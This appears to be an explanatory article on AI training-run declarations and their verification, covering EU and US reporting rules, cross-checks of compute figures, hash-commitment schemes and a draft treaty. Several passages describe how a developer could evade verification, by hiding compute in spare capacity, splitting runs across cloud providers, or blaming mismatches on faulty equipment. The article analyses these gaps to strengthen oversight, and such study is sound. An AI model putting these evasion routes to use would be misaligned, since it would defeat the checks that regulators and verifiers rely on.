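# What an AI training-run declaration should contain

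## What a training-run declaration is

A training-run declaration is a report in which an AI developer tells a verifier about a large training run, the computation that sets the weights of an AI model. The developer can be a company or a state body. The verifier, who checks the report, can be a regulator, a foreign state, an international body or an auditor. A declaration need not be public, and the developer can make it before, during or after the run.

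Some duties of this kind already exist in law. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, a set threshold of training computation. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly notice of large runs planned for the next six months. It proposed the rule under an executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and the text is available in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Sixteen AI companies also made voluntary promises at the 2024 Seoul summit to assess their models' risks before and during training, and to share with governments the details they could not publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) sets out what that sharing might consist of.

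The AI Act leaves the contents of a declaration rather open, so a declaration could be one number or a long document. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, points out that the Act asks for "the information necessary to demonstrate" that a model meets the threshold.

Verification comes after declaration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to another party's actions. The Board expects that chips able to attest to their own use would take a few years to develop and install widely, so it would begin with simpler tools such as self-reporting, though it says self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions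 and still finds that states could probably verify many international agreements on AI, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment.

### What happens in a training run

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, which is the plan for using those numbers to turn an input into an output. Training is the search for good values of the weights.

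Preparing for a training run takes months. In Erben and colleagues' approximate timeline, a developer plans its computing infrastructure three to twelve months ahead, decides on the architecture and the amount of data one to three months ahead, and runs small trial versions ("scaling experiments") in the last weeks to predict how the big run will behave. It then commits a cluster of tens of thousands of specialised AI chips, housed in one or more data centres and connected by a fast network.

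The run repeats one step an enormous number of times. The chips take in a batch of data, mostly text cut into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The run lasts perhaps two to six months. At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work. Checkpoints also matter to a verifier, because without them only the final weights would remain as a record of the run.

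All of this is pre-training. Developers then train the model further, on worked examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal adjusts the weights toward whatever succeeded. This later stage used to be small. For R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, it took about 20% of the compute budget, and Erben and colleagues say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier. A form that covers only pre-training therefore misses part of the run. In reinforcement learning, some of the training data does not exist until the model produces it. A developer that updates a model continuously may also have no clear start and end date to declare.

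### FLOP and compute thresholds

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. The proposed US rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. The EU's threshold is 10^25, and a developer whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. According to the law firm Freshfields, the US proposal covers any training run of more than 10^26 operations and the acquisition of any sufficiently well-networked cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second.

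Chips never reach their theoretical peak in practice. Large runs typically achieve 20 to 60% of it, a share called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the 10^20 mark would pass the EU threshold in about three days and the US one in about 29.

LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several reasons to count the operations used in training: compute is essential to training, it is quantifiable, developers can estimate it beforehand, and verifiers can check it afterwards. Compute at these scales is also expensive enough that universities and small firms fall below the threshold. But it is a crude measure of danger. Erben and colleagues report that pre-training compute closely tracks how well a model predicts text but does not reliably predict its performance on any individual task, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability.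 They would use thresholds to select the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations for that reason.

### What a declaration could list

Belfield lists eight items for a company to share before a large run, from dates and FLOP to the names of outside testers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, goes much further and includes the weights, the data and the training code, under technology that keeps them confidential. The table sorts the candidate items into eight lines and marks what a developer can know and when.

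| Item | What the developer would state | Before the run | Only after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total | Training compute in FLOP, with the method of counting | Estimate | Final figure |
| Hardware and location | Type and number of chips; site, owner and power source of the cluster | Yes | Actual utilisation, chip failures |
| Dates | First and last day of training | Planned dates | Actual dates |
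| Data sources and volume | Origin, kind and amount of training data | Plan for pre-training data | Data that the model generated during reinforcement learning |
| Architecture and code | Design and size of the model; training program and settings | Yes, once the scaling experiments are over | Mid-run changes; the final weights |
| Expected capabilities | Forecast of the model's abilities and of any risk threshold it may approach | Yes, as a forecast | Whether the forecast held |
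| Evaluation results | Scores on tests, including tests for dangerous abilities | No, only the test plan and the testers' names | Yes, though checkpoints give early readings |
| Safeguards | Security, monitoring during training, limits on use | Security and monitoring plans | Measures for the finished model, and how well they work |

Much of the "before" column consists of plans and forecasts, and a developer can get a forecast wrong without lying. If the form has a single box for "compute", the verifier cannot tell an honest estimate that turned out low from a false total. Erben and colleagues want developers to give notice in stages, first when they have settled how much compute the run will get, then more fully when training ends, and again when the model is final. In their timeline, the first notice could come days to two weeks before the run starts, but in their recommendation it could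 come three to four weeks before. This inconsistency suggests that outsiders know little about these schedules.

The items can also be checked against one another. Belfield notes that training time, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be in some proportion to one another, because they are linked by scaling laws, the observed regularities between a model's inputs and its performance. A verifier can have some confidence in the four figures if they are consistent, and has reason to ask questions if they are not. This check catches carelessness and clumsy lies, but a developer that understates all four figures consistently would pass. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's own numbers with one another cannot expose a determined fraud.

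### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can fail in two ways. What the developer declared may be false, which is a failure of correctness, or the developer may have left out something that it had to declare, which is a failure of completeness. Baker and colleagues build their whole scheme on this distinction. They have organisations make two kinds of declaration, one about the large clusters they own and one about how they use large clusters, and they divide the verifier's work into four subgoals:

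- 1.A: the declared uses are accurate. The developer really did the training it describes, and the declared data and code really produced the declared model.
- 1.B: the declared uses comply with the rules. A developer might declare quite honestly that its data included biological sequences that an agreement forbids, and hope that nobody notices.
- 2.A: the declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses.
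- 2.B: there are no undeclared large clusters, whether inside known data centres or standing alone somewhere else.

Subgoal 1.A is correctness, and subgoals 2.A and 2.B together are completeness. Subgoal 1.B is neither, because it concerns what the developer did rather than how well the developer reported it. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and smaller uses mostly fall outside the scheme.

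Completeness needs its own evidence. Suppose a developer declares that run A used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the developer's own data centre from March to June. The verifier inspects the site, repeats parts of the computation and confirms that every line of the form is true. Meanwhile, the developer trains a second model, run B, on chips that a subsidiary rents abroad, and doesn't declare it. The checks on run A would give the same results whether or not run B existed, so they can't reveal run B. If the verifier knows about the rented cluster, it can ask what the chips were doing from March to June (2.A). If not, somebody has to find the cluster first (2.B).

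AI developers usually rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Renting helps a verifier, who can check the developer's account against the cloud company's own billing records. But it also lets a developer evade the rule by splitting its work among several cloud companies, each of which sees only its own portion.

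Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a cheat needs only one gap. Suppose a verifier would catch a false form 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 20% of the time. A developer that wants to cheat will hide a cluster, so the scheme as a whole will catch it about 20% of the time. Making the form more detailed would help the verifier catch false forms but not hidden clusters.

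Small violations under separate subgoals can add up to more than the overall limit. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a developer could hide 6 × 10^25 FLOP in spare hours on declared clusters and another 6 × 10^25 FLOP on an undeclared one. Neither amount alone would exceed the limit, but the total would. The proposed remedy is a buffer, such as checking each subgoal against half the overall limit, which would catch both amounts in this example.

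### Three purposes that need different contents

How much any of this matters depends on what the declaration is for.

The most modest purpose of a declaration is to warn a government about a training run. Belfield recalls that until recently a state would first learn of a powerful new model from the company's own announcement. With notice, a government's testing institute can reserve staff for the month when training ends, and its cyber agency can help protect the cluster from spies. The useful items for this purpose are the dates, the location, the approximate compute and the expected capabilities. They must come early but need not be exact, because testers can still plan around the end date if the compute estimate is wrong by half. A warning about one run is useful even if the government never hears of another, although governments also want to know that no secret runs are going on in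 their territory.

Enforcing a compute limit leaves far less room for error. The total has to be accurate near the limit, and completeness becomes the main problem, since the easiest way past a limit is to run computations where the verifier is not looking. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would have an auditor establish that the visible compute goes where the company claims and that no hidden compute exists. These requirements are close to Baker and colleagues' accuracy and completeness, applied to all of a company's compute. The limit may not apply to single runs at all. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to restrict the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. Their example disclosure lists 64% for that purpose, 19% for serving customers and 7% as idle. A form about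 one training run could not supply those figures. However, a verifier enforcing a compute limit has little reason to know what was in the training data.

The compute total hardly helps to verify rules on how models are built, such as a ban on certain kinds of data or a requirement for safety measures in the architecture or training code. The verifier has to run tests on the data, the code and the model, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. For this reason, Baker and colleagues regard declarations of cluster ownership as much less sensitive than declarations of use. They think that even with full access, a verifier could check a rule covering 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because training on a small forbidden portion takes little compute. A total ban on some dangerous dataset, perhaps the rule a government would most want, is therefore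 one of the harder rules to verify.

These different aims lead to four views of what a declaration should contain. A short notice would state a run's dates, place, size and expected capabilities, and the developer would supply more only if the verifier asked. A full technical record would give the verifier confidential access to the data, code, settings and checkpoints. It would also include cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that fix a file's content without revealing it, so that the verifier could detect later changes. A declaration of all computing use would report everything a company's chips do, including training runs. A declaration of capabilities and safeguards would describe what the model can do and what the developer has done to keep it safe, and would omit most of the training inputs.

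## The case for a short notice with more detail on request

Supporters of a short notice want a developer to report only a few facts that it knows before a large run starts: the approximate compute, the dates, the cluster and the company responsible for the result. Officials would then know whom to call and could demand more if something in the notice looked odd.

A short notice takes companies little work because, as Belfield argues, they already hold all the information he would have them share. It also leaves few secrets in government files. Following up with requests for more detail is practical because the industry has very few companies. When the US Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, so officials could have asked each company follow-up questions individually.

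A government can also require a short notice without settling the harder questions first. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats notice as a first stage that regulators could build on. They might later ask for a structured argument that the planned run is acceptably safe, as they do for nuclear power stations, and later still require their approval before a run starts.

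### Belfield's list

In his paper of January 2025, Belfield gives a purpose for each of the eight items that a company could share before a run:

- Expected start and end dates. Testing institutes and security agencies can plan their work around them.
- Expected compute, in FLOP. The government learns whether the run will cross a legal threshold, and gets a rough idea of its energy use and emissions.
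- A description of the pre-training data, such as how much biological sequence data it includes and what the company has done to prevent data poisoning (the planting of harmful examples). This helps officials to judge whether the model might assist with biological weapons, or whether criminals might have compromised it.
- The expected capability level, and whether the model will approach a risk threshold. Governments can prepare for what is coming, and can later compare the forecast with the result.
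- How the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training. Forecasts can be wrong, so governments will want to know that somebody is watching for surprises.
- The cluster's location, owner, main energy source and total computing power. This helps to reassure a government that no run is going on without its knowledge. The owner's name also tells officials who can answer further questions.
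- Physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures. These protect the weights from theft and the run from sabotage, and a government can see where the company needs support.
- Which internal and external groups will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. After training, outsiders can check whether the company did what it promised.

The dates, the compute and the cluster with its owner would fit on half a page. The plans for monitoring, security and testing would not, and under this view they belong in the second stage, when officials ask for them. A full description of the data or the expected capabilities could also be long, but the short notice could give just the volume of data and the forecast capability level, both of which Belfield needs for his cross-check.

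### How a mismatch prompts questions

The cross-check works because the figures constrain one another. A cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second would perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day run at full speed. If the developer declares 2 × 10^26 FLOP, utilisation is about 26%, which is within the usual range of 20 to 60%. If it declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP, utilisation is about 6%, and an official would want to know why. There may have been a long hardware failure, the run may have needed only part of the cluster, or the developer may have used the remaining capacity to train a second model.

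Scaling laws allow the same kind of check on data volume and expected capability. A developer that declares enormous compute and very little data may have a good reason, or may have left a dataset off the form. A capability forecast far below what that much compute usually produces is also worth asking about. But Belfield concedes that scaling laws are not an exact science and that training can produce surprises, so an odd forecast is weaker evidence than an impossible utilisation figure.

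The check also limits how short a notice can be, because a single figure can't be inconsistent with anything. An official who is supposed to ask for more "when something looks wrong" needs at least the compute, the duration and the size of the cluster.

### What the United States asked for

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broad models with tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. The companies had to report on three matters:

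- their current and planned training, with the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting it;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order also required the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers that trained large models. Those reports had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. They would have given the government a second account of a run, from a company other than the developer.

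The department's Bureau of Industry and Security began with a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal comes very close to a short notice with more detail on request. Each quarter, a company would email the Bureau to identify the large runs and cluster acquisitions it planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. After a notice, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

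The Bureau's questions had to cover the order's three matters and any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The Bureau justified the questions mainly on the grounds that defence suppliers would need to know whether they could rely on the models. Its list of topics did not expressly include the location of a cluster, although the order did. The Bureau could still have asked about it, because the list was not exhaustive.

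The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. The order counted machines in a single data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. The Bureau kept the peak, raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre requirement. A cluster with a slower network would have fallen outside the duty, but a fast one spread over several buildings could have come under it. The proposal's definition of training was wide enough to include reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

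Quarterly reporting works for runs planned well ahead. A company that knew in July of a run due to start in December would report it on 15 July. But if the company decided in late April to start a run in June, it would not have to report that run until 15 July, after training had begun. This may not happen often, because developers tend to plan their infrastructure many months ahead, but a rule meant to give early warning could easily have required a separate notice for late decisions.

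A note in the U.S. Code records that the order was revoked on 20 January 2025. The Bureau had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which the revocation left in place. Its spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposed reporting rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That listing does not require companies to report anything.

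Federal policy has since moved to voluntary access. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) directs agencies to design a framework in which developers can give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order stops short of licensing. Under such a framework, officials may be able to test a model before most customers see it, but developers don't have to tell them that a training run is about to begin.

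### What the EU asks for

The EU's first notice is mandatory and very short. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which the AI Act presumes to carry "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says the notice should contain, in particular, the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and how the developer estimated it. The guidelines do not call for dates, the cluster used or a description of the data at this stage.

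The developer should estimate the model's compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission, so the notice could arrive just after the run has begun. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer should keep monitoring the model's compute for as long as the model exists. The Commission treats the developer's later training as part of the same model's life, so a model can cross the threshold even after its release.

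A developer can argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission then expects much more detail. The developer should supply actual or forecast test results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the data preparation and the training techniques. The developer bears the burden of proof, and planned safeguards are not a valid argument. In the EU, the longer declaration therefore comes first from developers that want to escape the extra duties, whereas under the theory of the short notice, only developers whose figures look wrong would have to provide it.

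Every developer of such a model must keep the longer record of technical documentation listed in Annex XI of the AI Act. Section 1 applies to all general-purpose models, and Section 2 adds requirements for those with systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice provides a form for Section 1 and covers Section 2 in its chapter on safety and security. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to have the information ready when they put the model on the market, update it when it changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's market release.

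The *Model Documentation Form* gives different readers different amounts of detail. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can request fields for itself or on behalf of national authorities. Companies that build the model into their own products ("downstream companies") receive their fields without having to ask.

| Field | AI Office, on request | National authorities, through the AI Office | Downstream companies |
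|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
| Parameters | Total, to two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | About 600 words in all | Same | Nothing |
| Type and origin of data | Tick boxes, such as web crawling or user data | Same | Same |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | About 300 words | Same | Nothing |
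| Cleaning and processing of data | About 300 words | Same | Same |
| Data volume | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under a month to over six | Nothing |
| Compute | Two significant figures, with the method | Order of magnitude, with the method | Nothing |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, with the method | Same | Nothing |

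An official could do much of Belfield's cross-checking with the figures in the AI Office's column. The form's sample entries for training time are 90 calendar days, 400,000 days of work by one type of Nvidia chip and 200,000 by another. The official could divide the chip-days by the calendar days to get an average of about 6,700 chips in use, then use the chips' known speeds to estimate the compute and compare it with the declared total (the Commission has its own methods for that estimate). National authorities receive only ranges and orders of magnitude, which would expose only gross errors. Developers can also write "N/A" for energy if their cloud company hasn't given them the information they need. The form has no field for where training took place or who owned the chips.

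These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce them, including by fining developers that fail to notify it. The July 2025 guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them. The duties apply to "providers", meaning organisations that put a model on the EU market. A developer that trains a large model and keeps it for its own use may therefore have no duties to the Commission.

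### The lists side by side

The table sets the main candidate items against Belfield's list, the American proposal and the two stages of the EU's system.

| Item | Belfield, before the run | US proposal, 2024 | EU notice | EU form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total | Expected FLOP | Only that the run exceeds 10^26 | Estimate, with method | Total, with method |
| Hardware and location | Site, owner, energy source, computing power | Acquisition of a large cluster; the 2023 order added its location and power | No | Chip-days and energy, but no site or owner |
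| Dates | Expected start and end | Runs planned within six months | No | Length of training |
| Data | Description of pre-training data | Not named | Only if the developer contests its status | Type, origin, volume and processing |
| Architecture | No | Not named | Only if the developer contests its status | Description and number of parameters |
| Expected capabilities | Level, and distance from risk thresholds | Not named | Only if the developer contests its status | No |
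| Evaluation | Names, resources and time of testers | Red-team results, after questions | Only if the developer contests its status | No |
| Safeguards | Security, and monitoring during training | Security, and fixes after red-team tests, after questions | No | Mainly data screening and rules for users |

Neither government's first notice contains enough for the cross-check. A developer could have announced a run in the American email without giving any figures, and the EU's notice has one figure and a method. The cross-check therefore depends on how officials get to the second stage, where they request more detail.

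The Bureau would have sent questions after every notice of a run or cluster, whether or not its officials suspected a problem. In the EU, the AI Office has to state a legal basis and a purpose for each request and may ask only for items that are strictly necessary, as the introductory note to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* explains. Those limits protect developers from requests made out of curiosity, and they may make companies more willing to cooperate. But developers need not have the form ready until the model goes on the market. During the months of training, the AI Office may have only a compute estimate, and it would be hard to justify a request on that alone. The American procedure is the better form of short notice, though adding dates, cluster size and expected compute to the first email would have improved it with almost no extra work.

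### A developer that intends to cheat

All of these lists depend on the developer's own account, and a few totals reveal little about a developer that is prepared to lie. The cluster in the earlier example could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the developer declares 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the implied utilisation of 26% looks normal. But if the chips actually ran at 60%, they performed about 4.7 × 10^26 operations. The difference, 2.7 × 10^26, is enough for a second run well above the American threshold and more than 25 times the European one. Because the declared figures are consistent with one another, they give no reason to ask for more detail.

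Asking for more detail does not solve this, because the same developer writes the answers. A longer account is harder to invent and a liar may make a mistake, but the verifier still has only the developer's word. Belfield doesn't claim that notices are enough either. To guard against an undetected run, he would in time give auditors of the largest data centres "ongoing, detailed, anonymized usage reports", and he suggests that regulators' inspections could then be compared with those reports. One method he mentions is sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.

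People inside the company are another source. The first recommendation in IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a think tank's comment on the Commerce proposal, was a voluntary channel through which individual employees and outside parties could report. A short notice may help employees somewhat, because an engineer who would struggle to find errors in a long technical document will probably know whether the company trained one or two large models that spring.

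## The case for declaring the full technical record in confidence

Supporters of a full technical record argue that a short notice is too easy to falsify. If a rival state declares only that a run used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a verifier can't trace that total to the computations behind it and has only the state's word for it. Supporters therefore want developers to declare the training code and settings, the data in the order the model received it, the checkpoints and the final weights. With those files, a verifier could repeat parts of the run and check whether they produce the declared results. The verifier could also work out the compute total from the record, because the model's architecture and the amount of data largely determine how many operations training takes.

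No developer would willingly send such files to a foreign government, since anyone who has the weights has the model. To protect the files, the proposal has the developer first submit cryptographic commitments in their place. The developer opens the files later, and only inside a secured facility that releases little more than "pass" or "fail".

One record can also be used to check compliance with many rules. Baker and colleagues point out that a compute limit, a required safety test and a restriction on training data pose much the same problem for a verifier. In each case, the verifier has to establish which model, data and code the developer used, and can then run the right test on them. If governments later agreed on a new rule, they could test existing records against it without designing a new form.

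### How a commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, so even a checkpoint that takes up terabytes has a hash that fits on one line. With a good hash function, changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to build a second file with the same hash. A verifier who holds the hash can therefore recognise the original file later without having seen it before.

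The approach goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model called Chinchilla. Put in order, his suggestions make a procedure of six steps:

1. Before training, the developer hashes its code, its settings and each planned batch of data, and gives the hashes to the verifier. The verifier learns how many batches there are, and can later show that the plan dates from before the run. It learns nothing about what the files contain.
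2. During training, the developer hashes every checkpoint it saves and reports those hashes too. The verifier learns how many checkpoints exist and in what order they come.
3. The developer keeps all the files. The verifier learns nothing new at this stage, and the developer pays for the storage until the checks are over.
4. The verifier picks some stretches of the run, partly at random, and the developer loads the matching files into the secured cluster. The cluster hashes them and compares the results with the hashes from steps 1 and 2. If they match, the verifier knows that nobody has altered these files since the developer committed to them. The files could still have been false from the start.
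5. The cluster takes one checkpoint, trains it on the batches that came next and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The two should agree closely but not perfectly, because chips introduce small random differences. The verifier learns that the declared code and data really do lead from the first checkpoint to the second.
6. The cluster runs whatever tests the rules call for, such as measuring the share of reinforcement learning or the final model's score on a benchmark. The verifier learns the answers and sees none of the files.

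The timing of the first two steps matters because a developer that handed over its first hash after training could spend months making up a more acceptable history for the finished model. A developer that commits to its data before training doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce, so it can't choose false data to fit them.

Hashes can leak a little information about the training data. A verifier could hash a well-known public document and look for the result among the developer's hashes to learn whether the document was included. The developer can prevent this by adding a random string to each file before hashing it.

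### Shavit's scheme

A record might pass all six steps and still describe a different run from the one the verifier cares about. Shavit proposes tying the record to the hardware. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its basic built-in software) would copy the piece of the model in the chip's memory and save a hash of that copy. Inspectors would later collect the hashes from a sample of the developer's chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained each one. A single chip holds only a slice of a large model, but that slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same slice.

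This arrangement makes the declaration larger than it first appears. A verifier can't tell from one slice whether it came from a huge run or a small experiment, so the developer has to keep records of every run on the sampled chips. The scheme also needs a directory of who owns which chips, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so step 5 repeats only some stretches. Shavit took that idea from "proof-of-learning", a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling disputes over who trained a model. His problem is harder because a developer deceiving a verifier has the true training record, unlike the cheat in an ownership dispute. The developer might also spend more on forging a second record than it spent on training.

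Shavit therefore requires that a good protocol accept a true record with a probability very close to 1, take at most time J to check it, and prevent any forger who spends less than time F from reliably passing. J should be small, and F large enough to make cheating impractical. He leaves open how to build a protocol with proven values of J and F. In the meantime, a verifier could keep some of its tests secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The developer would then have to commit to its record without knowing which tests it would face.

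Shavit acknowledges a limit to this guarantee. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knows of no straightforward way to tell from a chip's activity whether it is training a model. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme could rule out forbidden runs only on the chips the developer let the verifier monitor.

### Declarations of ownership and use

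Baker and colleagues would extend this approach to cloud companies, because their two declarations, on ownership and use, apply to any organisation that owns or uses AI computing on a large scale.

In the ownership declaration, an organisation reports its large clusters and any large quantity of chips it has spread over many places. It could report them through a register of individual chips, which would make checking easier, but the scheme doesn't strictly need one.

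The declaration of use contains the model weights, the training code, the training data, and the usage data, which is what people typed into a model and what it answered. It also includes whatever else the checking method needs, such as the intermediate results of computations and information on hardware utilisation. This covers much more than a training run, and Baker and colleagues note that a verifier interested only in AI development could skip or simplify parts of the scheme.

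The declaration of use is the more sensitive of the two because a competitor could profit directly from the weights and algorithms in it. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar danger.

Inside the secured facility, each side has a reason to distrust the other's software. A developer that can read the verifier's tests in advance can prepare a model to pass them, but tests it can't read might be copying its secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit the damage by letting only very little information leave, perhaps one word per test, and by having an agreed program restrict what the tests may do. The program might let a test run the model but not read individual weights.

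### Evidence of every workload

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes the most demanding version of the case. It is a working draft about rival states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. Its author expects that a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and everyday use, would not be enough to expose secret development. The draft would instead require evidence that uniquely identifies every workload, down to each pass of data through a model.

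The strength of this argument depends on the rules being enforced. The draft's examples include approval of every AI system before use and a list of forbidden uses, such as secret influence campaigns. A compute total can't show whether a developer broke either of those rules. If a rule only limits the size of training runs, a total that the verifier could trace to real computations might be enough. The author also seems unsure, and asks readers whether the requirement is "trying too much".

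The draft also changes who makes the commitments. In Shavit's scheme, the developer hashes its own training record and the chips provide a cross-check. In the draft, the verifier's devices, called network taps, automatically copy and hash all the traffic on the cables into and out of a group of chips. The developer receives the same stream of hashes, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving the building. The developer keeps the underlying traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which job. This manifest is the declaration, and it labels evidence that the developer can no longer change.

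When the verifier challenges some of the hashes, the developer supplies the traffic behind them to computers inside its own facility. Each side relies on its own computer there, and both repeat the work. There are three ways to fail:

- The developer can't produce the traffic, or what it produces doesn't match the hash. It has failed the challenge outright.
- The traffic matches, but repeating the computation gives a different result. The developer may have described the job falsely, or some equipment may have malfunctioned.
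- The two computers disagree. No result leaves the facility, and an investigation begins.

Only the first failure has an agreed meaning. For the others, the parties would need to agree in advance on how to tell an equipment fault from a lie. Otherwise, a cheat could blame every mismatch on faulty equipment, and a suspicious rival could treat every fault as a violation. The draft does not specify a procedure for this.

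Its worked example is a single user request. Training would be harder to monitor because huge volumes of data pass between chips, so the taps would have to either enclose the entire cluster or record that internal traffic too.

### A draft treaty with inspectors in the room

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write similar demands into treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This would outlaw the largest runs covered by today's reporting laws, and the duty to declare would apply to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

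Under Article IV, a state would report each such run before it starts, whether the state itself or an organisation on its territory was carrying it out. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the treaty's technical body could ask for any further documents. Several conditions follow:

- The body's staff get supervised access to the data, at the training site or through a secure method that the body has approved. The developer keeps a log of who looked at what, and inspectors may not take away data or storage devices.
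- An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
- The inspectors check that the code uses only training techniques on an approved list.
- The body approves a set of small mid-run changes in advance, and the developer reports any that it makes.
- The developer hands over checkpoints on request, including the final model. If they show worrying abilities, the body can order a pause.

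A FLOP estimate is enough to place a run between the two thresholds, but identifying the techniques the run uses requires the code. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they limited compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Separate articles on hardware would require each state to submit, within 120 days, a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and to update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Operators of the registered sites might also have to declare what their chips are doing, and the technical body could rerun some of those jobs to check the declarations. If the body couldn't verify what some of the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips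 off.

Article IV relies on people to protect secrets, whereas Shavit's proposal uses hashes. Inspectors may see the code and data directly, and supervision and access logs are supposed to stop them from copying anything. States could introduce this arrangement sooner than an untested technical system, but more people would learn the secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. The technical body would also share information about declared runs, including those in other countries, with the United States and China.

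The low threshold adds to the inspectors' work. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week, so inspectors would probably have to read code and data from many small firms and research groups. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, expected reports from at most 15 companies.

### Handing the material to one's own government

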